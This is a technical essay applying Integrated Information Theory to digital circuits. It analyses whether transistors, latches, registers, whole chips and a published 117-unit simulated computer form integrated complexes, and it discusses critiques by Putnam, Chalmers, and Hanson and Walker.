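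A cell that meets the conditions can be a unit but is not necessarily one. By the 2023 formula, the two nodes of an isolated cell have a φs of 2 when the update is one gate delay, the same as the clockless pair of latches. A single unit can have a φs of at most 1, so the complex is the pair of nodes, not the cell as one macro unit. The cell could act as one unit only within a larger complex with a higher φs than the pair.

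Latches make this difficult in a clocked chip. A closed latch contains an intact loop but ignores its input. In the usual design, opening the latch breaks the loop to let a new bit in, and signals then run one way through the two inverters. A latch could therefore be a unit only while the rest of the circuit cannot influence it.

The same wiring rules out the flip-flop. In their tollbooth paper, Hanson and Walker call flip-flops the building blocks of a digital circuit, as neurons are of a brain. A flip-flop has two latches, and modelling the nodes inside them restores the loops that the half-cycle model of the toggle left out. But when the clock is low, only the second latch has an intact loop, and nothing from the first can enter it. When the clock is high, the latches swap roles. Influence between the latches runs one way at most, so all the nodes together have a φs of zero. Only the latch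 with the intact loop passes, and which latch that is changes twice per clock cycle.

### A register of eight bits

An eight-bit register is made of eight flip-flops that share a clock, though a programmer treats it as one thing that holds a number from 0 to 255. When the register stores a new number, each flip-flop takes the bit on its own input wire, regardless of the states of the other seven. Cutting one flip-flop off from the others therefore changes nothing, so the φs of the eight together is zero and the register is not a unit.

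Shared inputs do not give one bit an influence on another, even though all eight bits respond to the same clock edge and a dip in the supply voltage could disturb them all at once. *System Integrated Information* (2023), which introduced φs, uses "fault lines" to mean places where weak connectivity allows a system to be divided, and these reduce its φs. A register has a fault line between every two bits, with no connection across it. Crosstalk between neighbouring wires could add a slight connection, but the eight bits would then have the same problem as the weakly connected pairs in the square.

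The two-state rule would be an obstacle even if the bits did interact. A register has 256 possible values but a unit has only two states, so mapping one to the other keeps only one yes-or-no fact about the number, such as whether it is zero. The 2018 rules would not have helped, because Marshall and colleagues restricted each black box to a single output element, though they noted that the framework could in principle allow more.

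Bits in a register can also influence one another through the logic that feeds results back into it. Suppose a processor repeatedly adds a number to a register, with the flip-flops as units and one clock cycle as the update. Carries travel only from low bits to high bits, so no bit can affect a lower one, and φs stays at zero.

If the processor instead rotates the register, every bit moves one place along and the last moves to the first position, so influence passes all the way round. By the 2023 formula, the eight flip-flops together have a φs above zero, and no smaller group does, because part of a ring contains no complete loop. The register would meet the conditions for a single unit while the processor kept rotating it. It would stop meeting them if the processor performed an addition in the next cycle, because φs depends on which paths the current control signals open.

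This result depends on taking flip-flops as the micro units. If the units are latches and each update is half a clock cycle, a closed latch breaks the ring at every flip-flop, so φs is zero even during a rotation. The register then fails the test whatever instruction the processor is executing.

### The whole chip as one unit

Treating a chip as one unit would map the states of its billions of bits onto just two states. IIT does not forbid such a drastic mapping, but the chip's parts together would first need to have a φs above zero.

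In an ordinary clocked chip, some parts have only one-way influence. The clock generator affects the latches, which do not affect it. The transistors that drive an output pin respond to the rest of the chip but do not affect it. Including even one such part makes the φs of the whole set zero. Even if the analyst leaves these parts out, closed latches prevent a complete loop of influence between registers at any one moment.

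A clockless chip can contain large loops that are complete at every update. If all the chip's parts formed an integrated whole, then by the 2023 formula they would need a φs above 2 to exceed that of an isolated two-inverter cell among them. The chip as a single unit could have a φs of at most 1, so its parts taken as many units would always have a higher φs, and the many-unit description would be the right one. The chip could be a single unit only inside a larger complex, such as a network of chips.

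That argument does not apply to the 2025 formula. Nearly error-free parts have a φs close to zero, but a single macro unit can have a φs of up to 0.427 if its behaviour is suitably uncertain. The many micro states behind each macro state could create that uncertainty. Under the 2025 formula, the answer for a clockless chip depends on the wiring and the mapping.

None of this rules out a chip being a complex made of many units. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues say that a large system can form a complex only if its units are themselves highly integrated and connected in a suitable pattern, such as a dense lattice. They conjecture that building units in several stages helps large systems reach a high φs, and note that biological systems often have such hierarchies. A chip also has a hierarchy, from transistors through gates and registers to processor cores, but its middle levels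 don't meet the conditions for such a stage.

### Levels that are useful to engineers

In IIT, a level can help to explain a system without being the level of experience. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues call the units at such levels extrinsic. They suggest that grains with a higher φs than most finer or coarser ones mark real divisions in a system, and give ion channels, synapses and neurons as examples in the brain. Neuroscientists need many of these levels, but only the one with the highest φs overall accounts for experience. Marshall and colleagues' 2018 paper was less strict. It defined a system's grain by a local maximum of Φ, and reported several such maxima for the same system.

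An engineer's register has a φs of zero, so it is not even a local maximum. It is still useful because an engineer can predict the registers from one clock edge to the next and ignore everything in between. *Intrinsic units* mentions research that searches for closed levels of description like this one, but treats its purpose as different from IIT's. A level can be perfectly closed even if its parts do not affect one another.

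The same paper lists work that IIT has inspired or influenced on causal emergence, the idea that a coarser description can have more causal power than a finer one. The list includes J. T. Sampson's 2024 thesis at San Francisco State University, *Integrated information theory of consciousness in conventional computing*.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that the analysis should begin with the system's own states, transitions and organisation rather than its hardware, because tying the units to hardware elements is a choice made from outside the system. It also allows a system to be conscious at more than one grain, so a simulation could have an experience at its own coarse grain regardless of what happened at a finer one. The first point is weaker against the 2026 rules than against an analysis that fixes the grain in advance, because those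 rules let coarser units replace hardware elements whenever φs is higher. But every coarser unit must still be built from micro units, and its parts must influence one another in both directions. A program can be well organised without meeting that second condition. The paper's second point conflicts with IIT's exclusion requirement, and calculating φs could not settle that disagreement.

In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall and colleagues agree that treating a computer's gates, registers and processing units as black boxes is natural. They report that even when they analyse their small computer at coarser grains, it fails to reproduce the causal structure of the system it simulates, partly, they say, because its intrinsic units do not match the parts that perform the relevant functions. The tests of the flip-flop and the register show how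 this mismatch can occur, since the part that passes is one closed latch, which holds a bit but does not help compute a new one.

### Why nobody can search every level

Even the eight-bit register is too large for an exhaustive search. If each flip-flop has about ten nodes, the register has 80, which gives 2^80, or about 10^24, candidate sets of nodes. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need 38 million years. The micro table would also have 2^80 rows. For a chip with ten billion nodes, the number of candidate sets has about three billion digits.

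Those figures cover only the choice of nodes. The analyst can turn each set that passes into a unit in many ways, using different mappings and update lengths, and the new units then form further sets. For each candidate, the analyst also has to find the cause and effect that the system specifies and the cut that makes the least difference.

The wiring alone can show that a set of units has a φs of zero, since one cut that removes no influence is enough to prove it. An analyst can discard huge numbers of sets this way without further calculation, but ranking the rest is much harder. Marshall and colleagues say that the bottlenecks in conventional computers permit further shortcuts, which a densely connected neuromorphic chip would not allow.

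One proposal for such chips is to test only the states and cuts most likely to matter, or to sample at random and report a margin of error. The proposal would also calibrate these methods on networks small enough for an exact calculation. Several quicker substitutes for φs already exist, but nobody has systematically checked them against it. Sampling has a particular weakness here, because it may miss the one cut that makes no difference.

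A search would have to start from the right micro units, which are finer than two-state nodes. Atoms and electrons influence their neighbours in both directions, so at that grain the circuit diagram no longer shows which sets have a φs of zero. The results below hold for two-state nodes, and the last column lists what could change them, either in a two-state model or at a finer grain.

| Level | Engineer's name | Deciding condition | Result | What could change it |
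|---|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | transistor | an experimenter must be able to set the unit itself | the node is the better unit | a model of the charge inside the transistor |
| One wire | node | none, if it is a micro unit | a unit; φs alone is zero for long updates | a shorter update |
| Four transistors | NAND gate | φs of the parts above zero | not a macro unit once it settles; its output node is a micro unit | a short update, with charge moving between X and Y |
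| Two inverters in a loop | memory cell or closed latch | φs of the pair above that of each node | can be a unit with an update of about one gate delay | the update length, the φs formula and the error rate |
| Two latches in a row | flip-flop | φs of the parts above zero | not a unit | overlap between the latches at a clock edge, or taking the flip-flop as a micro unit |
| Eight flip-flops | register | φs of the parts above zero | not a unit | crosstalk, or a rotation if flip-flops are the micro units |
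| Everything | clocked chip | φs of the parts above zero | not a unit | two-way influences that the circuit diagram omits |

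## The published analysis of a small computer

Searching a real chip exhaustively is infeasible, but a working computer can be far smaller. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay and colleagues designed a computer with 117 two-state units and applied IIT to it. IIT's developers had published conclusions about computers about ten years earlier, but without such a calculation.

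### Predictions before the calculation

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch described how to assess a computer that simulates a brain. The analyst should take its physical components, such as transistors, work out what each one can affect and what can affect it, and find the scale in space and time at which integrated information is highest. They did not do this for any computer, but they suspected that the machine would break down into many small complexes at the time scale of its clock, because each element in a digital circuit receives few inputs and drives few other elements (small fan-in and fan-out).

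Tononi's encyclopedia article *Integrated information theory* also predicts many small complexes, but at the time scale of transistor switching, which is picoseconds. In a 3 GHz chip, a clock cycle lasts about 33 gate delays, so the time scales in the two predictions could differ by a factor of 30 or more. The article argues that a digital computer's transistors could not be grouped into larger elements that have the causal power of neurons and are connected to give the brain's causal structure. It does not prove this, and IIT had no detailed test for such groupings at the time. The article makes an exception for neuromorphic computers, whose silicon parts could in principle form neuron-like elements.

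The argument from fan-in is weak on its own. According to the same article, a large two-dimensional grid of simple elements could be highly conscious, even with every element switched off. An element in such a grid may connect only to its nearest neighbours, so having few connections per element cannot be enough to rule out a large complex, and the arrangement of the connections must matter too.

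### The target and the computer

Findlay and colleagues published their analysis in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025. They compared pairs of systems, each consisting of a basic stored-program computer and a system it simulates exactly. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, so a user can change what it does without rewiring it.

The first system to be simulated, the target, has four units called P, Q, R and S. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall and colleagues describe the parts of the computer that simulates it:

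| Part | Role |
|---|---|
| Data registers | hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S |
| Program and instruction registers | hold the target's transition probability matrix (TPM) |
| Multiplexer | combines the simulated state with the stored table to find the next state |
| Buffers | hold the next state until the data registers can take it |
| Clock and frequency dividers | determine when the data registers change |

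A multiplexer is a circuit that uses some of its inputs to select which of the others to pass on. Here, the four bits in the data registers select an entry in the stored table. A frequency divider turns a fast clock signal into a slower one.

The target system reaches its next state in one update, while the computer needs eight, during which its data registers hold the old state. Both systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely, so they are functionally equivalent apart from speed.

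The table takes more room than the target itself. Four two-state units have 16 joint states, and the computer must store a four-bit successor for each, for a total of 64 bits.

### One complex against twenty-four

Marshall and colleagues report the results for the finest grain in the model. In the table below, Φ is the total over a complex's cause–effect structure, like the totals for the tollbooth networks, not the older measure with the same symbol.

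| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole system | above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | high for a system of four units | 6 or less in each complex |

The most integrated of the three-unit tollbooth networks had a total of 21.01. The highest total for any complex in the computer is less than a third of that. The 24 totals cannot be added to give a score for the whole computer, because IIT treats each complex as a separate entity.

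*Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will based on IIT, lists memory registers and the clock among the parts with a positive φs. The program alone needs 64 bits, so the 24 complexes cannot include a separate one for every stored bit. The essay calls the computer an aggregate of "dust" because nothing in it exists as one large entity. Tononi's 2015 article had called such a computer a perfect zombie with zero Φ. The calculation supports this for the computer as a whole, but IIT would still attribute a minimal experience to each of the 24 complexes.

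The registers and the clock are the parts that pass, which makes sense because a register that holds its bit from one update to the next acts on itself, and a clock built from units needs a loop to keep going. The 2023 formula gave a similar result for the self-inverting flip-flop.

Marshall and colleagues say that the fragmentation is robust across the computer's states. They also changed the target to four units, W, X, Y and Z, that follow Rule 110. Under this rule for a row of two-state cells, a cell's next state is 1 if the cell or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are 1. The new target had a substantially different cause–effect structure from PQRS, but the computer's small structures stayed much the same.

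That result follows from the design, because a new program changes the bits in memory but not the wiring. *Only what exists can cause* makes the stronger claim that the computer's structures would be identical whatever it simulated. Marshall and colleagues' description, "qualitatively similar", is safer because φs depends on the present state, which includes the program.

The second target strengthens the argument against computational functionalism. A computer whose structure hardly changes cannot match two targets with substantially different structures, even though it reproduces the behaviour of both. With only one target, a critic could suspect that the mismatch came from an unlucky choice of system.

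The result for the 117-unit computer applies to a type of architecture, not to computation as such. Matthew Cook proved that a long enough row of Rule 110 cells can carry out any computation, so a machine made of physical Rule 110 cells would be a general-purpose computer with a completely different layout. The analysis does not show what complexes such a machine would contain.

### Why the computer comes apart

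The whole computer has a φs of zero because of how it is wired. The clock determines when the data registers change, but the data registers do not affect the clock. The program registers send the stored table to the multiplexer, and the simulation does not change the program. Either of these one-way influences makes φs zero for any set that contains both ends of it, including the whole computer. This explanation and the uncited calculations below come from applying IIT's rules to the published design.

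Marshall and colleagues attribute the absence of large complexes inside the computer to bottlenecks, central parts that many causal interactions have to pass through. The simulated bits can affect one another only through the multiplexer and buffers, whereas the target's units affect one another directly.

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis and colleagues give an example of a bottleneck with six units. Unit A receives redundant inputs from the other five and sends outputs back to them. The complex with the highest φs consists of A and just one other unit, and each of the remaining four is a complex on its own. The six units together are not a one-way system, since every unit can reach every other through A, but their connections are too weak or redundant for the whole set to have a higher φs than the smaller sets.

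A bottleneck can therefore break up a system even when it has paths in both directions, whereas a one-way influence makes φs exactly zero. This is a better explanation than the 2015 fan-in argument, because PQRS forms a single complex even though each of its units can have at most four inputs from within the system, one more than a Rule 110 cell has.

The computer does have one large loop. Bits leave the data registers, pass through the multiplexer and the buffers, and return to the data registers as the next simulated state. The timing of the clock may prevent even this loop from forming a complex. Suppose that the clock opens the data registers for one update in every eight, and that its present state reveals its previous one. As in the self-inverting flip-flop, the clock is a background unit, so the loop's effects depend on the clock's present state and its causes on the clock's previous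 state:

| Moment | Can the buffers affect the data registers next? | Could they affect them in the previous update? | φs of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers open | yes | no | 0 |
| One update later | no | yes | 0 |
| The other six updates | no | no | 0 |

Both sides of the loop would have to be complete at the same moment, and on these assumptions they never are.

### Does the result hold for larger computers?

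Marshall and colleagues argue that the computer could grow to any size and simulate any target while its causal structure stayed simple and fragmented. *Only what exists can cause* also states that the conclusion does not depend on the size of the computer or the target, though it leaves aside neuromorphic and quantum computers.

The argument is strong for the computer as a whole, because adding memory or a larger multiplexer would not let the rest of the machine influence the clock, so φs would remain zero. The claim that no large complex would form inside is harder to establish, because a larger computer would need a different design. A table for *n* two-state units needs *n* × 2^*n* bits. For 300 units, that is about 6 × 10^92 bits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer that simulates a brain would instead have to store a rule for each neuron and calculate the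 neurons' states a few at a time.

Such a machine would have arithmetic circuits, several layers of memory and many routes between them. It would probably still have bottlenecks, since a few processors would do the work of billions of neurons. But the evidence would then be an argument about computer architecture, supported by one small case.

In their abstract, Findlay and colleagues conclude fairly cautiously that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour without replicating human experience, "possibly" even by simulating the neurons in the brain.

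### What the model leaves out

Findlay and colleagues build both systems from simple Boolean units. The model contains no voltages, wires or transistors. Tononi and Koch's prediction concerned physical components, with transistors as the example, so the calculation tests a related claim at a coarser grain. *Only what exists can cause* calls the Boolean units logic gates, but it also describes causal links among the individual transistors of a memory register.

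The substitution is reasonable if each Boolean unit represents the output node of a gate that has had time to settle. But an engineer would have to use several gates to build a unit with many inputs, which would add nodes and delays. The extra nodes could change which small sets become complexes, but the clock would still act on the registers without being affected in return.

The model also gives every unit the same update interval. Real gates have different delays, so some outputs change while others are still settling. A shorter interval could represent this, but it could also change the number of complexes. Under the 2023 formula, a single node has a high φs when the update interval is much shorter than a gate delay. If all 117 units were nodes with such a short interval, many units that belong to no complex in the published model could become complexes on their own. The count of 24 complexes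 therefore depends on the chosen grain, but the value for the whole computer would remain zero.

The published model includes the clock among its units, which also affects the count. It treats the clock as hardware with its own causes and effects, which fits IIT's emphasis on the physical machine. A cycle-by-cycle model would leave the clock out. When included, the clock is one of the few parts of the computer with a positive φs, although it contributes nothing specific to the simulation.

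No Boolean model of the gates can rule out complexes that depend on two-way influences at a finer grain, such as those between atoms.

The formula for φs has also changed since the analysis. After Findlay and colleagues revised their paper in March 2025, Mayner and colleagues added a cap that gives deterministic systems a φs of zero. The target and the computer follow the same fixed sequence of states, so both appear to be deterministic. If all their units are ideal gates, the new formula gives a φs of zero for the target, the whole computer and all 24 complexes, which removes the contrast between one complex and many.

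A little noise would restore some of it. Suppose each unit takes the wrong state once in 1,000 updates:

| Set of units | Highest φs that the cap allows |
|---|---|
| One register unit | 0.0014 |
| Four-unit target | 0.0058 |
| Whole computer | 0.17, but the one-way influences keep φs at zero |

The cap rises with the number of units, so the new formula favours larger sets as long as influence passes through them in every direction. The target would probably remain a single complex. The 2023 formula did not give larger sets this advantage, so some of the computer's small complexes might merge or change their borders, and identifying the complexes under the new formula would require a new calculation.

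### Coarser levels of the same computer

The most important choice is whether to analyse the computer gate by gate. Because the simulation is exact, the bits in the four data registers, read once every eight updates, follow the same transition table as P, Q, R and S. If the registers counted as the units and eight updates counted as one, the computer would have the same φs and cause–effect structure as the target. The result that the computer and the target differ therefore depends on IIT's rules for what can be a unit.

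According to Marshall and colleagues, the computer still fails to match the target at coarser grains because its intrinsic units do not correspond to its functional parts and because its bottlenecks prevent a complex with a high Φ. They refer to *Intrinsic units* for the details.

Under these rules, the four registers could fail to match the units of the simulated system. If each register is a macro unit that updates once every eight micro updates, the multiplexer and buffers become background units that carry signals between the registers. IIT lets each background unit carry signals for only one macro unit, but the computer has to combine all four simulated bits somewhere in the multiplexer. A unit that combines them can keep its real input from only one register. The procedure replaces its inputs from the other three with random ones, so most of the target's table is lost.

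An analyst could try to avoid this by redesigning the computer so that each of the four registers has its own multiplexer and buffer, and treating each register, multiplexer and buffer together as one macro unit. IIT's procedure leaves the inputs to a unit's own parts intact, so the multiplexer could read the other registers. The grouping would still fail if the clock worked as assumed above, because the loop inside each unit would never be complete on the cause and effect sides at once. The parts would then have a φs of zero, so they could not form a unit.

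These two failures do not cover every possible grouping. The 117 units have about 1.7 × 10^35 subsets. For four of those units over eight updates, the number of possible mappings to a two-state macro unit has about 1.3 billion digits. An exhaustive search is impossible even for this small computer, so any general claim about its coarser levels has to rely on arguments about wiring.

A proof would have to show that no permitted grouping gives a large complex, not only that the obvious ones fail. It would also have to use the current formula for φs, because grouping many micro states together can create uncertainty that allows a higher φs under the 2025 cap. The 24 complexes at the gate level have low φs. Under IIT, a coarser system with a higher φs would replace any of them that it overlapped, even if it did not resemble the target.

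### The proposal to analyse neuromorphic hardware

Marshall and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to conventional computers with a modular design. The neuromorphic computer that they plan to model next has many parts that work in parallel and do not send everything through a few central components. They would look for its complexes first, then program it to simulate a small target and compare the two cause–effect structures. They mention three possible outcomes:

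- The neuromorphic computer has little or no integrated structure.
- It has a rich structure that is unrelated to what it simulates.
- It has a rich structure that matches the target's.

The third outcome would show that some hardware can reproduce a system's causal structure along with its function. It would not support computational functionalism, since the 117-unit computer performs the same function without that structure. The second outcome would be harder to interpret, because IIT would attribute to the machine a substantial experience unrelated to its task.

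To compare two structures, the analyst needs a measure of distance that ignores the names of the units. Marshall and colleagues suggest trying every way of matching the units of one system to those of the other and keeping the smallest distance. The number of possible matchings grows from 24 for four units to more than 3.6 million for ten, so they plan to look for approximations.

They also want to add controlled randomness to both systems, in line with the 2025 formula, and tune the neuromorphic computer so that its coarse behaviour has the same probabilities as the target's. This would test the use of deterministic systems, the choice that matters most for the original result, because under the 2025 formula a deterministic target no longer has any integrated information to reproduce.

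Marshall and colleagues expect to derive the TPM of a neuromorphic system directly from its design. That is realistic for a simulated model, but less so for a physical platform such as BrainScaleS, which uses analogue circuits to imitate the changing voltages of neurons. The analyst would have to decide how to divide those voltages into two states and how long an update should last. Noise margins and a clock make these choices easier in a digital chip. Small differences between nominally identical analogue circuits would also make the real TPM differ from the designed one.

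Tiny Blue Dot's *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures* describes a related three-year project led by Tononi at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The project's full title includes the aim to "demonstrate a dissociation between artificial intelligence and consciousness", so it starts with an expected answer. The result of the neuromorphic study is harder to predict, because IIT's developers have said since 2015 that such hardware could in principle support structures like those of a brain.

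## Whether the theory may use the digital description

Engineers can predict the contents of a working chip's registers from one clock edge to the next using only bits. Good predictions are not enough for IIT, because it treats the units and their effects on one another as what physically exists. Some critics argue that bits depend too much on human convention to count as such units, and others that IIT has no good reason to describe the chip in finer detail than bits. The calculations below without a cited source apply IIT's published rules by hand and do not come from a published analysis.

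### Are bits only a convention?

Albantakis and colleagues hold that what a system is for itself cannot depend on an observer, but bits appear to. A gate whose output is low only when both inputs are high is a NAND gate if high voltage means 1, but a NOR gate if low voltage means 1.

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on a wire does not change φs, because it renames rows and columns of the transition probability matrix (TPM) without changing any of the probabilities. The choice of where to divide the voltages does matter, and the hardware favours dividing them at the switching point. Gates push voltages away from that point and towards ground or the supply, regardless of how the two states are labelled.

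In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that hardware hardly limits such descriptions. He claimed that every ordinary open system, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 has its own set of states. Putnam calls the first, third, fifth and seventh sets A and the other three B. Under these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as a machine that alternates between two states would.

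Chalmers replies that an implementation must do more than match what happened on one occasion. The rock must go from A to B however it came to be in A, and even if the sunlight falls on it differently. Every transition in the automaton's table also needs a physical counterpart, including transitions from states that the machine never enters on that run. A TPM covers both requirements, since the experimenter imposes every state in turn.

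Chalmers then concedes that a very simple device can meet these demands. It needs a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a separate run of the clock, so the combinations of clock and dial states are enough to cover every state and transition of any automaton without inputs. Chalmers then develops a stricter account of implementation, based on a more suitable class of automata.

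IIT excludes the clock and dial for a different reason. Neither affects the other, so together they have a φs of zero, and no mapping of their joint states can define a unit. Among the mappings that remain, IIT uses the one that gives the complex the highest φs. This answers the objection that an observer chooses the mapping, but the mapping IIT selects may differ from the one the engineer uses.

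Some of Putnam's critics object that his states are unnatural jumbles. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. IIT has no such distinction either. Suppose a circuit restores every voltage below 0.5 V to 0 V and every voltage above it to 1 V. An engineer would call the low voltages state 0 and the high ones state 1. The next state is then certain, so the 2025 formula gives a φs of zero. A different division assigns about a quarter of the low voltages to state 1 and a quarter of the high ones to state 0, but keeps 0 V in state 0 and 1 V in state 1. If all voltages have equal weight, the unit now keeps its state with a probability of about 0.744, which gives the single-unit maximum of 0.427.

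IIT would allow this odd mapping only if the finer parts of the circuit passed the tests for a macro unit. But those tests do not favour the neater digital division of the circuit. Signal restoration shows that the bits reflect something physical in the chip, but that is not enough to make them the units of a complex.

### Does silicon have two-state atoms?

IIT assumes that a complete account of a system starts from the smallest units anyone can manipulate and observe, which Albantakis and colleagues call atomism. They hope that the probabilities connecting such units could eventually account for everything physical, without separate laws of nature or properties such as mass. In Marshall and colleagues' version, the smallest units have exactly two states, and their updates cannot be divided into shorter ones.

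Nobody has identified such a level in silicon. Measuring an electron's spin along a chosen direction gives one of two results, but an experimenter can prepare the spin to point in any direction. The electron's position has far more than two possible values. Albantakis and colleagues ask whether a finite set of discrete units is incompatible with current physics, and list this possibility among the ways IIT could be wrong.

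Binary digits can represent any finite number of states, but that does not solve the problem. Suppose the smallest element in some material had four states and went through them in a fixed cycle. Two bits, X and Y, can represent it in more than one way:

| Codes for the four states, in order (X, Y) | Rules for the next bits | φs of X and Y together, 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | Y always flips; X flips if Y is 1 | 0 |
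| 00, 01, 11, 10 | X copies Y; Y takes the inverse of X | 2 |

The element and its behaviour are the same in both rows, but X and Y form a complex only with the second code, where each bit affects the other. With the first code, X never affects Y, so the pair is reducible.

Marshall and colleagues would deny that a four-state element could be the smallest, because something inside it would have to distinguish the states. If the element has two parts, an experimenter can set them separately and learn which code matches them. But if a four-state element without parts exists, IIT has no rule for choosing between 0 and 2.

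Marshall and colleagues accept that a real analysis cannot start from the full microphysical TPM. They also call a constant TPM a convenient assumption, because they expect the true TPM to change with every update. In IIT's defence, neuroscientists do not have the full TPM for a brain either, and they can still test the theory on brains. IIT predicts high Φ in waking and dreaming, and low Φ in dreamless sleep and anaesthesia. Albantakis and colleagues report that researchers have successfully used measures of complexity inspired by IIT to classify people as conscious or unconscious.

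That defence is much weaker for a chip. People can say afterwards whether they were conscious, so researchers can check the measures against those reports. There is no accepted sign of consciousness in a chip, so an error about its smallest units could go unnoticed.

Quantum physics raises a further difficulty, because the probabilities in a TPM are products of the individual units' probabilities. Two electrons can be entangled so that their spins always point in opposite directions, although each is equally likely to point up or down. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives a one-in-four chance that both point up, which never happens. In an ordinary circuit model, a correlation like this would mean that the model was missing a unit. Marshall and colleagues note that even a complete model of a quantum system may not make the units independent.

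They refer to *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (Albantakis, Prentner and Durham, 2023), which extends IIT to discrete quantum systems, such as quantum logic gates. The extension measures the integrated information of a mechanism, IIT's word for a subset of a system's units. It shows that IIT's mathematics can accommodate entanglement, but it does not identify the smallest units of a transistor or give a φs for a chip.

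### Does integrated information depend on the level of description?

The two codes for a four-state element are a small version of Hanson and Walker's argument. Their two tollbooth controllers go through the same eight steps but use different binary labels for them, and only one controller has feedback between its flip-flops. They conclude in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* that IIT fails at one level of description and cannot be tested at another.

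At the higher level, the two controllers are the same eight-state automaton. A researcher who judges consciousness by behaviour must reach the same verdict on both, but IIT gives them different values, so Hanson and Walker count the theory as falsified. At the lower level, where the bits are separate, the controllers differ. Nothing in their behaviour could show whether that difference affects consciousness, so at this level Hanson and Walker call the theory unfalsifiable.

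The controllers differ in their wiring, not just in their labels. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* describes an experiment that could detect such a difference. One machine has two registers, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*. At each step, *x* copies *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if exactly one of *x* and *u* is 1. A second machine has no loops, because it uses a new pair of nodes for each step, and it produces the same outputs for a fixed number of steps. An experimenter can hold *y* at 1 for the whole run by fixing one register in the first machine, but has to fix a separate node for each step in the second.

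An experimenter who intervenes inside the machines can therefore tell them apart. This does not show that the difference matters for consciousness, and IIT's developers accept that behaviour cannot settle that question. Albantakis and colleagues make the same point with their own tollbooth networks. Hanson and Walker's argument is strongest for readers who think behaviour must be the final test of any theory of consciousness.

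Some details of Hanson and Walker's analysis are out of date. They calculated Φ, the measure from an earlier version of IIT, and treated flip-flops as the units. The 2026 rules require the analyst to start from finer units. If the units are latches and each update is half a clock cycle, closed latches break every loop between flip-flops, so each controller as a whole has a φs of zero and the contrast between the controllers disappears. The contrast could return in versions of the controllers without a clock.

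Hanson and Walker raised a separate problem in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (2023). The earlier version of IIT repeatedly selects the largest or smallest of several values without always giving a rule for breaking ties. Different ways of breaking them can give different values of Φ for the same system, sometimes including both zero and a positive number.

Ties still occur in the current version. Suppose two perfect AND gates each take both gates' current outputs as inputs. If both outputs are now 0, the earlier state could equally well have been 00, 01 or 10, and IIT requires one of these to be selected as the cause. Here φs is zero whichever is selected, so the tie does not matter. In 2023, Albantakis and colleagues published a procedure for resolving ties, but they also list ties in symmetrical systems among the choices that remain open. Digital circuits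 contain many identical parts, so ties are likely to be common in them.

### Can perfect logic have any integrated information?

Mayner and colleagues, whose 2025 formula appeared in a journal in April 2026, start from a memory bit that never fails. An experimenter can set the bit to 0 and to 1 and discover that it always keeps its state. Left alone at 1, however, the bit has only one possible past and one possible future. Mayner and colleagues argue that it cannot make a difference to itself, because it has no alternatives. They therefore require two things of a system and use the smaller:

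- **Differentiation** is the cap on φs, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the selected next state, given the present one. It measures how far other states remain possible.
- **Specification** is *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*), where *q* is the average probability of that next state over all present states. It measures how strongly the present state favours that next state.

The same two quantities apply to causes. For a unit that keeps its state with probability *p*, whichever state it is in, *q* is one half:

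| Chance of keeping its state | Differentiation | Specification | φs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.763 | 0.152 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.976 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At 0.5 the unit is equally likely to take either state, whatever its present state. Digital memory is extremely close to the last row. If a bit fails once in 10¹⁷ updates, its φs is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1, so a program that applied the formula directly would return exactly zero.

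The difference between these two values is negligible in size, but IIT also uses φs to determine which units can exist. If every micro unit is perfectly deterministic, no set of them has the positive φs that the parts of a macro unit must have. The model then has no macro units and no complexes at any grain.

Mayner and colleagues stress that noise is only one possible source of alternatives, since a macro unit can be uncertain even if its parts are nearly deterministic. However, under the 2026 rules for units, the parts must have some noise of their own to form a macro unit.

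A memory cell shows how much can depend on this. Take an isolated loop of two inverters with an update of one gate delay and very rare errors, whose two nodes qualify as a macro unit. The cell stores a bit as either 01 or 10. The other two joint states, 00 and 11, are unstable, and in this model each leads to the other. There are 14 mappings over one update:

| States that the mapping separates from the rest | Number of mappings | Does it distinguish the two stored values? | φs while the cell stores a bit |
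|---|---|---|---|
| one stored value | 4 | yes | close to 0 |
| both stored values together | 2 | no | close to 0 |
| the two states in which a chosen node is 1 | 4 | yes | 0 |
| one unstable state | 4 | no | 0.158 |

The mappings with the highest φs put both stored values in the same macro state, so writing a new bit into the cell would not change the state of the macro unit. According to IIT, it would therefore not change any experience the unit had. A mapping over several updates might have an even higher φs.

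If the error rate is exactly zero, the pair no longer qualifies, so rounding a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁷ to zero changes the highest φs in this model from at least 0.158 to zero. Real hardware always has some noise, so an IIT analysis of a chip should include the error rates that engineers normally leave out.

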